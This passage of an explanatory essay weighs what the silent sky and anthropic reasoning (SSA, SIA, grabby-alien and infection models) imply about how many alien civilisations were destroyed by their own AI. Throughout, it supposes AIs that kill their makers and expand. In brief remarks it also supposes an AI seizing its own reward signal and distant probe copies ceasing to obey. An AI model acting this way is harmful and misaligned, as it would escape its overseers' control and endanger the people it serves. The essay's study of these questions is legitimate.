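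A better objection is that some AIs would never try to colonise the galaxy. An AI might seize control of its own reward signal and care about nothing else, although it would still have a reason to protect the signal. Machines might also stop when their makers die out, as Dougan (2026) imagines in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*. In his scenario, species disappear through low birth rates and their machines stop because they were only tools. He takes the silence as a sign that machines never become conscious, since conscious ones would have colonised the universe. That doesn't follow, because a machine could copy itself across the galaxy without being conscious. The species he imagines also wouldn't count as destroyed by AI, because they die out from low birth rates.

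But machines that stop when nobody maintains them do fit Garrett's automated war, because weapons that can destroy a civilisation need not be able to run a mine or repair a power station. The visibility argument doesn't apply if the weapons stop working too. It applies best to a superintelligence that kills its makers and survives, since anything clever enough to defeat a whole civilisation could presumably build a rocket.

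### How reliably would they have to stay quiet?

A few quiet AIs would not explain the silence, because a single AI that expanded could fill the galaxy. In an online exchange with Ben Golub, Hanson and Sandberg in June 2026, Gavin Leech gave quiet outcomes probabilities of 20%, 5% and 2%, or 27% in total, and admitted the numbers were made up. If $n$ civilisations each build an AI with an independent 27% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them stay quiet is $0.27^n$, which is about two in a million for ten civilisations.

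It matters a great deal whether the AIs' chances of staying quiet are independent. The 27% might instead express our uncertainty about a single fact that holds everywhere, such as whether interstellar dust destroys every probe or none. Then either all the AIs stay quiet or none do, and the chance of silence is 27% however many there are. In an intermediate case, there is a 20% chance that every AI has a 95% probability of staying quiet, and an 80% chance that every AI has only a 10% probability, which still averages 27%.

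| Number of AIs | Independent | Intermediate case | All alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 12% | 27% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.1% | 27% |

The last column suits physical obstacles, which would be the same for every civilisation, but it is much harder to defend for preferences. The astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues call explanations that need every civilisation to make the same choice a "monocultural fallacy", and Kipping cites them with approval. AIs built by unrelated species for unrelated purposes seem unlikely to all choose to stay at home.

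If AI has destroyed a very large number of civilisations, even a tiny chance of each AI spreading makes it likely that at least one did. Suppose that AI destroyed the 100 million civilisations implied by Garrett's figures. Each AI's chance of spreading would have to be about seven in a billion for there to be an even chance that none did. Dying with their makers would explain the silence only if AIs did so almost every time. Anyone who accepts the large total must therefore assume either that a physical barrier prevents interstellar expansion or that civilisations destroyed by AI hardly ever leave a working AI behind.

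### What if they travel almost as fast as light?

An AI that expands slowly announces itself long before it arrives. If it starts at a distance of $d$ light years and spreads at speed $v$, its light takes $d$ years to reach us and its probes take $d\,c/v$ years, where $c$ is the speed of light. The warning time in years is therefore

$$w = d\left(\frac{c}{v} - 1\right)$$

An AI travelling towards us from 50,000 light years away at a tenth of light speed would be visible for 450,000 years before it arrived. At 99.9% of light speed, it would be visible for only 50 years. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that this removes the puzzle of the silent sky. Civilisations can ask about the silence only where nobody has arrived yet, and if nearly everyone who can be seen has already arrived, those still asking should expect an empty sky.

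Another commenter replied that speed makes no difference, because fast colonisation would have prevented our observations just as surely as a visible wave would. On this argument, our existence is evidence against fast AIs.

A simple model, worked out here for illustration, shows how they can both have a point. Let $N$ be the expected number of expanding AIs whose light has had time to reach us. Assume that they start at random times and places, and ignore the expansion of the universe. In any given time an AI's probes travel $v/c$ times as far as its light, so they cover $(v/c)^3$ times the volume. That is also the share of the $N$ AIs that should already be here. The chance that none has arrived and none is visible is $e^{-N}$ at any speed. But if we take it as given that none has arrived, the chance of an empty sky rises to

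$$e^{-N\left(1-(v/c)^3\right)}$$

The table shows the result when $N$ is 5.

| Speed | Warning from 50,000 light years | Share already here | Chance of an empty sky, given that nobody has come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 450,000 years | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 years | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 5,600 years | 73% | 26% |
| 99% | 500 years | 97% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 50 years | 99.7% | 99% |

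The choice hardly matters for slow AIs, because an empty sky is very surprising either way, but it matters a lot for fast ones. If we count our existence as evidence that nobody came, the probability of what we observe is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, in every row. If we think we could not have observed anything else, we should use the last column, where the silence is almost no evidence about AIs that travel at 99% of light speed. *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) compares three rules for this kind of reasoning, which the next section covers.

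There are also engineering problems. The LessWrong commenters suggested many ways to launch a tiny probe at 99.9% of light speed, but no convincing way to stop it at its destination. Some also doubted that it would survive collisions with gas and dust on the way.

### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use the selection effect in a model that divides aliens into two kinds. Loud aliens expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control, while quiet aliens fail to do at least one of these. The model simplifies loud civilisations into "grabby" ones, which all expand at the same speed, stop only when they meet each other, and prevent independent civilisations from arising in the space they hold. The model applies equally whether a species or the AI that replaced it does the expanding,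 so a civilisation destroyed by its own AI still counts as loud if that AI settles a million galaxies.

The model has three parameters:

- The first is a power, $n$, which describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. If evolution must get through $n$ steps that each normally take far longer than a planet has, the chance of finishing by time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate. Twice the time then gives 64 times the chance.
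- The second is the rate at which grabby civilisations appear. They estimate it by treating humanity's date as a typical date for one to begin, whether or not our descendants actually become grabby.
- The third is the speed of expansion. They infer that it is high, because slow expanders would cover large and noticeable parts of our sky.

Hanson and colleagues built the model to explain why humans are so early. Many stars will shine for far longer than the Sun, and under a power law nearly all advanced life should appear on their planets in the distant future. They calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets also stay habitable for less than about 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain our early date because no other civilisation can evolve in a region they have already taken, so any that does evolve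 must do so before they arrive.

They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. We see none of them because they expand so fast that if we were in a position to see one, it would probably be here already.

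The results for quiet civilisations bear most directly on the count. Suppose that grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones, each quiet one becomes grabby with probability $p$, and quiet ones last a million years on average. The lower $p$ is, the more quiet civilisations there must have been for every grabby one. Hanson and colleagues find that $p$ must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, and below about one in ten million for us to expect one active now.

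The expected number is proportional to $1/p$, so the same reasoning applies to Garrett's total. For 100 million civilisations to have lived and died in the Milky Way, $p$ would have to be around one in a trillion (a rough extension of their result, not a figure they give). If superintelligence regularly killed its makers and then expanded, $p$ would be far higher. On this model, either very few civilisations in our galaxy ever built lethal AI, or that AI almost never outlived them and spread.

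The model can be challenged on several points. The puzzle of our early date depends on the idea of hard steps, which Kipping notes has been forcefully disputed by biologists and others. The model also treats our own date as typical, which means estimating a rate for the whole universe from a single case. Ivliev objects that grabby civilisations are visible by definition, whereas real civilisations might spread without changing how anything looks.

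### Kipping's simpler version

Kipping's own model drops the hard steps and the visibility. Each galaxy has some constant chance of producing a self-spreading technology, which Kipping calls an infection. The infection then moves outwards at a fixed speed and leaves no room for new observers wherever it goes. The only other parameter is the earliest date at which an infection can start. If $X$ is the expected number of infections that would have reached a given galaxy by now, the share of galaxies already infected is

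$$f = 1 - e^{-X}$$

If infections began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at one tenth of light speed, about one galaxy in a million must have produced one for half of the universe to be infected today. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough, because a front that moves ten times as fast sweeps through a thousand times the volume in the same time.

This limit is quite sharp because the untouched share of galaxies falls exponentially as slow but thorough expanders become more common. If they arise in one galaxy per million, about half of galaxies remain untouched, and it would be no surprise that ours is one of them. At ten per million, only about one in a thousand remains untouched. So unless we are very lucky or owe our existence to a selection effect, these expanders arise in fewer than about one galaxy in 100,000. The limit covers every AI that killed its makers and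 then took over all the territory it could reach, even invisibly, but not an AI that scatters a few probes and leaves planets alone.

It also allows for a great many such AIs in total. At one per million galaxies, 100 billion galaxies would contain 100,000 of them, nearly all very far away.

### Could an AI spread without being noticed?

In Popov's "rationality filter", a civilisation becomes too complex for its members to manage and hands its strategic decisions to AI, which does not choose to expand for prestige.

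Ivliev replies that a civilisation would still have reason to expand, because a single catastrophe could destroy everything it has on one planet, and backups elsewhere would help it survive. He writes the condition for keeping backups as $pV > c$, where $p$ is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation without backups, $V$ is the value of surviving it, and $c$ is the share of the civilisation's energy that the backups would use. One probe a year for 10,000 years could reach the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years, and none would have to be visible from another star.

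The inequality leaves out the risks that backups create. A probe may give away its owner's position. An order would take 1,000 years to reach a copy of an AI 1,000 light years away, and the copy may have decided not to obey long before it arrives. Ivliev says that the launching civilisation would keep the power to shut its probes down, but that looks optimistic over such distances. An AI that had just overthrown its makers might be especially wary of creating something it could not control.

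Naudé describes a different reason for silence, known as the dark forest after a novel by Cixin Liu. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak civilisation can quickly become strong, so the safest course is to hide and destroy anyone it discovers. Naudé supports this with a simple game in which striking first is the best strategy, but the result follows from the payoffs he chose, in which the attacker loses nothing by striking and friendly contact is worth nothing. He does mention that a strike might reveal where the attacker lives. The same fear also supports the opposite policy, which he takes from Miller and Felton, of occupying the neighbourhood before someone worse does.

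If civilisations expand discreetly, we can infer much less from silence. According to Universe Today's account of Ivliev's paper, failing to find the heat of a galaxy-wide civilisation would not mean that the galaxy is empty. Ivliev still concludes that old, stable civilisations with AI-run industry in space probably never arose within reach of us, because at least one of them would have sent something here. That conclusion is premature, since he also says the probes would be small and inactive and that nobody has searched for them properly. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks that even asteroids mined by such probes would be hard to tell from natural ones.

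### Searches for waste heat

Large-scale engineering should be much easier to find. A civilisation or AI that wanted most of a star's energy could surround it with a swarm of collectors, known as a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The energy ends up as heat, however it is used. Ellery gives the sphere's expected temperature as 200 to 400 kelvin, so it would glow most strongly in the infrared, at wavelengths of about 10 to 20 micrometres, but the dust around young stars and red giants glows in much the same way. Searches with two early infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no Dyson spheres.

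An AI that did this to every star in its galaxy would make the galaxy dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. The G-HAT survey used data from a later satellite, WISE, to look for such galaxies among about 100,000, and Ivliev reports that it found no obvious case. None was turning more than about 85% of its starlight into heat. If we treat the survey as a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 are in that state. The result is weaker evidence against an AI that uses a tenth of its galaxy's starlight, and no evidence against one that runs on a single star.

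Project Hephaistos has looked for the same kind of heat around individual stars. In 2024 it announced seven candidates from about five million stars. Within weeks, a team of radio astronomers that included Garrett found radio sources close to three of them. Distant dusty galaxies behind the stars would explain both the radio emission and the extra heat. Sharper radio images of one candidate have since supported that explanation. The other candidates may have similar causes, and nobody has confirmed any of the seven as artificial.

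### How strongly does silence count?

The likelihood ratio measures how much the empty sky should change anyone's mind. If no expanding AI has ever arisen, an empty sky is certain. If the expected number is five and they travel at a tenth of light speed, the probability of an empty sky is 0.7%, so silence favours "none" over "five" by about 150 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up more than 99% sure of "none". If the AIs travel at 99% of light speed, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1, provided that we take our own existence as given. A million AIs that died along with their makers would leave the sky as empty as if there had been none, so the ratio in that case is 1 to 1.

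A civilisation that kept control of its AI and used it to settle the galaxy would be as visible as an AI that had killed its makers and done the same. The silence of the sky therefore limits how many civilisations have sent anything out into space, but it does not directly measure $k$, the share of AI builders that their own AI destroyed.

However, the LessWrong post argues that, given the silence, the more confident we are that the Great Filter lies ahead, the less we should expect to die from an expanding AI, and vice versa. If many civilisations reach our stage and AI usually kills them and spreads, the sky should be full of AIs. The following example uses invented probabilities, with each combination equally likely at the start.

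| Civilisations at our stage | Main danger they face | Before looking | After seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Expanding AI | 25% | 0% |
| Many | A disaster that leaves no trace | 25% | 33% |
| Few | Expanding AI | 25% | 33% |
| Few | A disaster that leaves no trace | 25% | 33% |

Seeing nothing in the sky lowers the probability that expanding AI is the main danger from 50% to 33%. If we then discovered that civilisations like ours are common, that probability would fall to zero, and we would have to worry about other dangers instead. If we discovered instead that expanding AI is the main danger, we could infer that few other civilisations have ever reached our stage.

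The economist James Miller has developed this into a Bayesian argument. If we had seemingly convincing evidence both that a late filter lies ahead of us and that hostile AI will kill us and spread, at least one body of evidence would have to be misleading. We might then reasonably be more hopeful than if we had convincing evidence for only one of these dangers. The argument depends on the AI being visible. If AIs are usually destroyed along with their makers, or survive but don't spread, AI could itself be the late filter, and evidence for one danger would support the other.

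## Does our own existence tell us how civilisations like ours usually end?

Humanity has survived its own AI so far, but this is not a reason for optimism, because only a civilisation that is still alive can ask how dangerous its AI is. Suppose a thousand civilisations are at our stage and AI will destroy 999 of them over the next two centuries. Today, all thousand can say that their AI has not killed them. They could say the same if AI were going to destroy only one of them. Our survival so far is equally probable in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is not evidence for either.

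This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. It is less clear what survival shows about dangers a civilisation has already survived. Suppose that on one theory, half of the civilisations that build AI are destroyed by it within ten years, and on another, none are destroyed that soon. By the usual rules of evidence, being alive after ten years favours the second theory by 2 to 1. But nobody can observe their own death, so some people would say that the survivors have learned nothing. Either way, a superintelligence that nobody has built yet could still be lethal.

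### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Olum quotes in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, one reasons as if one were a random draw from "the set of all observers in one's reference class". The reference class is the group one counts oneself among, such as all humans or all conscious beings, and SSA doesn't specify which group to use. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one gives more weight to worlds that contain more observers one might be.

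Grace's summary of her thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, treats both rules as ways of weighting possible worlds. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of a world before one considers one's own existence, $n_w$ the number of observers in it who could be oneself, and $R_w$ the number in the reference class. The new probability of the world is then proportional to

$$P(w)\,n_w \ \text{ under SIA} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(w)\,\frac{n_w}{R_w} \ \text{ under SSA.}$$

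Suppose two worlds seem equally likely at first, and every planet at our stage has the same population. In world A, 1,000 planets reach our stage and 1 of them goes on to spread through space, so a late filter stops 999 civilisations in 1,000. In world B, only 1 planet reaches our stage, and it spreads, so the only filter is an early one.

World A contains 1,000 times as many observers in our position, so SIA favours it by 1,000 to 1, which makes a late filter almost certain in this example. For SSA, suppose first that the reference class contains only observers at our stage. The fraction of the class in our position is then 1 in both worlds, so the odds stay even and SSA gives no reason to expect a late filter.

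But the result for SSA changes if the reference class also includes later people. Suppose a civilisation that spreads eventually has a trillion times as many people as a planet at our stage. Then about one in a billion observers in the class are at our stage in world A, and about one in a trillion in world B, so SSA also favours A by almost 1,000 to 1.

| Rule | Odds of A to B | Our chance of spreading |
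|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1,000 to 1 | 0.2% |
| SSA, only observers at our stage | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SSA, later people included | almost 1,000 to 1 | 0.2% |

This is why Grace found that the rules mostly agree. SSA raises the expected size of a future filter as long as the reference class includes at least some of the people beyond it. She also examined full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which weights a world by the chance that anyone in it has exactly one's own experiences. FNC usually gives similar answers to SIA. In her view, people who accept any of the three should expect larger filters ahead, even before philosophers settle which is right. The exception is SSA with the narrow reference class.

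### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) makes the argument with a diagram of three possible worlds, which Hanson described in *Very Bad News*. Each world has three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second and before space colonisation in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third. The world with the late filter therefore has three of the five planets at our stage, and SIA raises its probability from 1/3 to 3/5.

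The real universe has far more planets, so the shift can be far larger. If less of the filter lies behind us, more of it must lie ahead, and more civilisations must have reached our stage. SIA favours worlds with many civilisations at our stage, so it favours worlds with a large late filter.

Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, quotes Grace on how strong the effect is. Suppose someone starts with a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects a future filter of at most a factor of ten. After applying SIA, they should be fairly confident of the large future filter. If the total filter is $10^{22}$, for example, ten billion times as many civilisations reach our stage when half of the filter (a factor of $10^{11}$) lies ahead as when only a factor of ten does. Multiplying the original odds of one in a billion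 by ten billion gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the large future filter.

Hanson had adopted SIA years earlier, partly because it blocks an older doomsday argument. About 109 billion humans have been born so far. A random human is a thousand times more likely to be the 109 billionth if 200 billion people will ever live than if 200 trillion will, so SSA favours the shorter future. SIA cancels this effect, because the longer future contains a thousand times as many people one might have been. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* addresses why SIA doesn't count against a late filter in the same way. A late filter removes only later civilisations, not those at our stage, and SIA gives no extra weight to people we already know we are not. Hanson wrote that he had now drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve humanity's refuges.

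Grace's argument also assumes that the past resembles the present. SIA would equally favour a universe with no late filter in which a great many civilisations reached our stage when we did, too recently for any to have spread. Such a coincidence seems very unlikely, but so did the large late filter in the example above before SIA multiplied its probability. How much SIA favours a late filter therefore depends on how unlikely one thought such coincidences were before applying SIA.

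### Which disasters would SIA predict?

Even if Grace is right, her argument doesn't show that AI is what destroys civilisations. If AIs had destroyed 999 civilisations in world A and then spread, 999 AIs would be expanding through space, and by the visibility argument we should see them. The extra destruction that SIA predicts should therefore come mostly from causes that leave nothing visible. A commenter on Grace's summary concluded that, under SIA, AI deserves less concern relative to other existential risks than people had thought.

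The example also shows that SIA lowers the absolute risk that Earth will produce an AI that kills us and then spreads. In both worlds, exactly one civilisation gives rise to something that spreads, which could be the civilisation itself or an AI that killed it. This risk can't be higher than the chance that Earth will produce anything that spreads, which is 0.2% under SIA and 50% under SSA with the narrow reference class.

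However, SIA gives no reason to think that quiet outcomes are rare, such as Garrett's automated war, which leaves only ruins. If SIA is right, many civilisations in our position have probably ended or stayed small. AI could have destroyed any number of them, provided that the AI also perished or didn't spread through space. Engineered diseases, other wars and a lasting lack of interest in space would fit the silence just as well.

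Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, objects that anyone who accepts Grace's argument should extend it to simulated people. A civilisation that spread across many galaxies could simulate people at our stage. If it devoted even a small share of its resources to this, the simulated people might outnumber all the biological ones by a trillion to one. We would then almost certainly be simulated, and SIA would favour worlds where some civilisation spreads. It would no longer give any strong reason to expect a late filter outside the simulation. A comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* similarly reports that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us.

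SIA can turn a one-in-a-billion possibility into a near certainty if it contains enough observers, and Grace's argument relies on this. Someone who accepts this reasoning for filters has no obvious reason to reject it for simulations, even though nobody may ever run such simulations and simulated people may not be conscious. Xu doesn't endorse SIA and claims only that its supporters should not draw Grace's conclusion from it.

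### What if we leave our existence out of the evidence?

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, follow Bostrom and do not count our own evolution as evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. They concede that the question is open and seems to depend on the choice between the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA).

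The remaining evidence is that we see no other civilisations. They write $N$ for the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, perhaps $10^{22}$, $p$ for the chance that such a planet reaches our stage, and $q$ for the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to become visible everywhere in the observable universe. The expected number of visible civilisations is $Npq$. We see none, so $Npq$ is probably no larger than about 1, which means $pq$ is no larger than about $10^{-22}$. This limits only the product, so we can't tell from it whether civilisations rarely reach our stage, rarely become visible afterwards, or both.

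As with Hanson's filter, a low $q$ would not necessarily mean that civilisations die out, because one that lived on its home planet for a billion years would also count as a failure.

Estimating $q$ from the silence requires a prior, which is a set of probabilities given to the unknown factors before looking at the sky. Verendel and Häggström split $p$ into $r$, the chance that simple life starts, and $s$, the chance that it then leads to a civilisation like ours. They tried three priors. In the first, $r$, $s$ and $q$ are independent, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the second, they are also independent, but every power of ten down to $10^{-100}$ is equally likely. The third also spreads the probability evenly over powers of ten but makes all three factors equal, on the idea that a universe may be generally friendly or hostile to complexity.

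They present their results as graphs for different numbers of planets. The following averages for $q$ are rough calculations from their priors, assuming $10^{22}$ planets.

| Prior | Before looking | After seeing nothing | After also finding simple life elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all values equally likely | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Independent, all powers of ten equally likely | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% |
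| All three factors equal | 0.43% | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 million |

With the first prior, the silence is alarming. But Verendel and Häggström point out that this prior gives a probability of only $10^{-50}$ to $r$ being below $10^{-50}$, and life might well be that rare. The second prior allows for this. With it, the silence hardly changes $q$, because a very low $r$ or $s$ can explain the silence just as well, and $q$ is low mainly because the prior made it low.

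The last column tests Bostrom's view that finding life elsewhere would be bad news. The first two priors support it, since common life would make $r$ a worse explanation for the silence. With the third, finding life raises $q$ about a hundredfold, because it suggests that the universe is more favourable to complexity at every stage. Verendel and Häggström think the third prior is too extreme to be a good choice, but it shows that whether the discovery would be bad news depends on how we assume the steps are related. The same assumption determines whether the silence is evidence of a danger ahead of us.

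### Why are we not in a huge civilisation?

Olum used SSA to calculate that we should almost certainly live in a galaxy-wide civilisation, which we don't. If the universe is infinite, as most theories of cosmic inflation imply, some civilisations must have filled their galaxies. A galaxy has perhaps a billion planets that could be settled, and with ten billion people on each, such a civilisation would have $10^{19}$ members, a billion times as many as ours. Even if only one civilisation in ten is that large, all but about one person in a hundred million belongs to one of them.

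Olum considers ten possible solutions. If fewer than about one civilisation in a billion ever became large, most observers would live in small ones like ours. Lethal AI could help explain such a low rate, but Olum finds it hard to imagine that war, accidents and every other danger together could stop all but one in a billion. He thinks the best explanation may be a combination of factors. For example, if only a tenth of civilisations get past each of nine hurdles, one in a billion gets past them all.

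Another possibility is that advanced civilisations contain very few individuals, or individuals so unlike us that they fall outside our reference class. A single machine mind that ran a galaxy would then hardly count in the comparison, even if it had killed its makers. Olum replies that some civilisations might colonise their galaxies without changing what their members are like, and that the chance of this seems higher than one in a billion. He concludes that either almost no civilisations grow large or the reasoning contains a mistake, but we can't tell which from his calculation.

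Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposite approach and uses the widest possible reference class, all conscious observers in all of space and time. Animals vastly outnumber humans, so we would be very unusual members of this class. To address this problem, Pereira weights each moment of experience by how much consciousness it contains, so that a human counts for much more than a mouse.

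Pereira then argues that if we built one superintelligence, there would probably be many, and their enormous minds would contain most consciousness. Human minds would then be very untypical. Since we should expect to be fairly typical, he concludes, we should lower the probability that superintelligence will ever exist. He does not identify anything that would prevent it. It might be too hard to build, or we might destroy ourselves first.

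If he is right, few civilisations have been destroyed by a superintelligence that went on to dominate its surroundings. But his argument would not be evidence against civilisations being destroyed by automated wars, or by a superintelligence that broke down soon afterwards, because neither would produce much conscious machine experience.

The main objection is that the argument depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only beings with roughly human minds, it excludes superintelligences and the argument does not work. Pereira says the widest class makes sense when we ask why we are ourselves and not some other conscious being. But that class makes us typical only after he weights beings by consciousness, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. With a different weighting, humans might be untypical even if no superintelligence ever existed. Another objection is that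 machines might lack consciousness. Pereira thinks this objection is unlikely to succeed, but his calculation would be the same even if the galaxy were full of unconscious machines.

### The case against both rules

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) begins with a parable about a teacher who believes that we should not be in a special position in history. The exact middle would be special, so the teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number of people still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. This calculation is as valid as the popular doomsday argument, which uses the same method to rule out our being near the beginning or the end, but it is compatible with an infinite future. The same method could exclude any other narrow part of history.

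This doesn't refute the more careful version of the doomsday argument, which compares the probability of one's birth rank under different totals. Lacki objects that the reasoning in that version leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose you give a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion. A randomly chosen observer is certain to be you if solipsism is true, but the chance is only one in 109 billion if all 109 billion humans so far have been conscious. SSA therefore multiplies the odds of solipsism by 109 billion, which should make you about 99% sure that nobody else is conscious.

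SIA avoids this but has the opposite fault. For someone who knows only that they exist, it makes a future in which our descendants fill the galaxy perhaps $10^{20}$ times more likely than extinction in 2100. Learning their place in history then makes the two equally likely again. Lacki finds the initial confidence absurd and thinks nobody really reasons this way.

Lacki suggests separating physical facts, which describe the world as an outsider would see it, from indexical facts, which concern where in that world one is. He illustrates this with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake you either on Monday only or on both Monday and Tuesday, and you cannot remember any earlier waking. Under SSA, you should favour the short experiment when you learn that today is Monday. Lacki says you have learned nothing about which version the experimenters chose, because somebody wakes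 on Monday in both. On the simplest application of this view, worlds A and B remain equally likely, because both contain somebody in our position.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, published this month, reach a similar result about existence alone. They imagine a reasoner called Alice whose evidence is that she exists and that she, of all observers, is the one doing the reasoning. If there are $M$ observers and each has a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of having exactly Alice's memories, the probability of her evidence is

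$$(\epsilon M)\times\frac{1}{M} = \epsilon$$

whenever $M$ is at least 1. A larger population gives Alice more chances to exist but makes it less likely that she is the one selected, and the two effects cancel. Her existence therefore counts only against theories on which there would probably be no observers at all. Without the second factor, Alice could sit in a windowless cell and become 99.9% sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues consider that an inappropriate conclusion to draw from so little.

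They also argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference, as long as the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice knows only that she was born in Wales, and every possible Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States seems equally likely to her. Being Welsh raises the probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4. This holds even if she counts herself among everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, because the larger class only adds more proportions to estimate. Applied to Pereira's question with the same flat prior, being human would raise the probability that most minds are human-like from 1/2 to 3/4, a much smaller shift than his argument may suggest. The shift would be larger for someone who initially expected machines either to outnumber us by a billion to one or not to exist at all.

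However, their method still supports a late filter, because Alice also knows that she lives at an early stage, before any spread into space. If the people who come after a successful civilisation count as observers, the probability of her evidence is the share of all observers who are at our stage. That share is almost 1,000 times higher in world A, as it was under SSA with the wide reference class. Brewer and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning in the doomsday argument, where they describe its effect as mild, but here it favours the late filter as strongly as SIA does.

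### If one rejects both rules

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA, even someone who also rejects SSA, has to accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. Olum adds that scientists need some rule like SSA or SIA. In an infinite universe, somebody has made every possible observation, including freak experimental results that point to the wrong theory. Unless we assume that our own results are fairly typical, no experiment can count against any theory. Lacki responds by describing each theory in enough detail to specify which observer gets which result, and then counting how often ours would occur. He thinks this achieves nearly everything the assumption of typicality was meant to achieve.

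Even without either rule, our existence shows that at least one planet has reached our stage, and it counts against theories that make this very improbable. Neither world A nor world B makes it very improbable, so the odds between them depend on how hard it is for life and intelligence to arise, a question for biology and astronomy. If those sciences found evidence that civilisations like ours are common, the silence would still point to a late filter, whether or not we accept SSA or SIA.

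## Could any observation ever bear on the question?

The only evidence so far is that we exist and have detected no other civilisations. Nobody has observed a civilisation destroyed by its own AI, so the question may not be empirical at all. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a question is empirical, and the tests give different answers.

### Verifiable, falsifiable or a matter of degree

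The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s, wanted a rule to separate science from metaphysics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle*, Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1928 that a statement has factual content only if one can at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its negation. Nobody has to be able to carry out the check. A traveller who landed on a ruined planet and read the machines' logs could learn that AI had killed the inhabitants, so our question meets this condition. Moritz Schlick required only that a check be logically possible, while Carnap came to require that the laws of nature allow it. A claim about a civilisation so remote that nothing from it can ever reach us meets Schlick's requirement but probably not Carnap's.

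Passing this test doesn't show much. A version that requires conclusive proof excludes scientific laws, because nobody can check every instance of a law, while a version that requires only some support lets in almost anything. For example, evidence for "this planet has ruins" also supports "this planet has ruins or time is jealous of space", because the second sentence follows from the first. The second sentence therefore passes even though part of it is nonsense. By 1950 Carl Hempel, who was sympathetic to the project, had concluded that it was "useless to continue to search for" a criterion based on logical links to observations.

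Karl Popper asked instead whether an observation could show a claim to be false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one of his complaints about verifiability was that it would make "unicorns exist" a scientific claim. Failing to find a unicorn in one place never rules one out elsewhere. "Somewhere, an AI has destroyed its makers" has the same form, so no amount of searching could refute it.

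Related claims are easier to test. One well-documented case of a civilisation destroyed by its own AI would refute "no AI has ever destroyed its makers", and one ancient civilisation living alongside its own superintelligence would refute "AI destroys everyone who builds it". Limiting the claim to the Milky Way helps a little, because the galaxy has a finite number of planets and one could in principle inspect them all, although erosion will have removed the evidence from some.

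A failed prediction rarely refutes a theory outright, because people can blame some other assumption. Someone who thinks AI is always fatal could deny that the ancient civilisation's machines were superintelligent. Popper accepted such defences only if they led to new predictions that might fail. For example, when Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and they found Neptune where the calculations put it. Popper also thought that unfalsifiable claims could be useful and might become testable later, as Copernicus's theory did.

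By the Bayesian standard, a question is open to evidence if only one possible observation would be more probable under one answer than under another. This question meets that standard, because we would be more likely to find the remains of a civilisation destroyed by its own AI if there were a billion of them than if there were none. Failed searches can also make the claim "somewhere, an AI has destroyed its makers" less probable, even though Popper's test excludes it.

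Finding no civilisation destroyed by its own AI would make it less likely that such deaths are common, but how much less depends on the search. If a search would find such a death with probability $d$ when they are common, finding nothing favours "never" over "common" by 1 to $1-d$. That is 10 to 1 when $d$ is 90%, but almost even when $d$ is one in a million. We therefore need to know what there might be to find and how likely we would be to find it.

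### What would a dead civilisation look like from here?

Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, used Earth as a test case to work out what various ways of ending our civilisation would look like from another star. Several of the signs would show up during a transit, when a planet passes in front of its star and the gases in its atmosphere absorb particular colours of the starlight.

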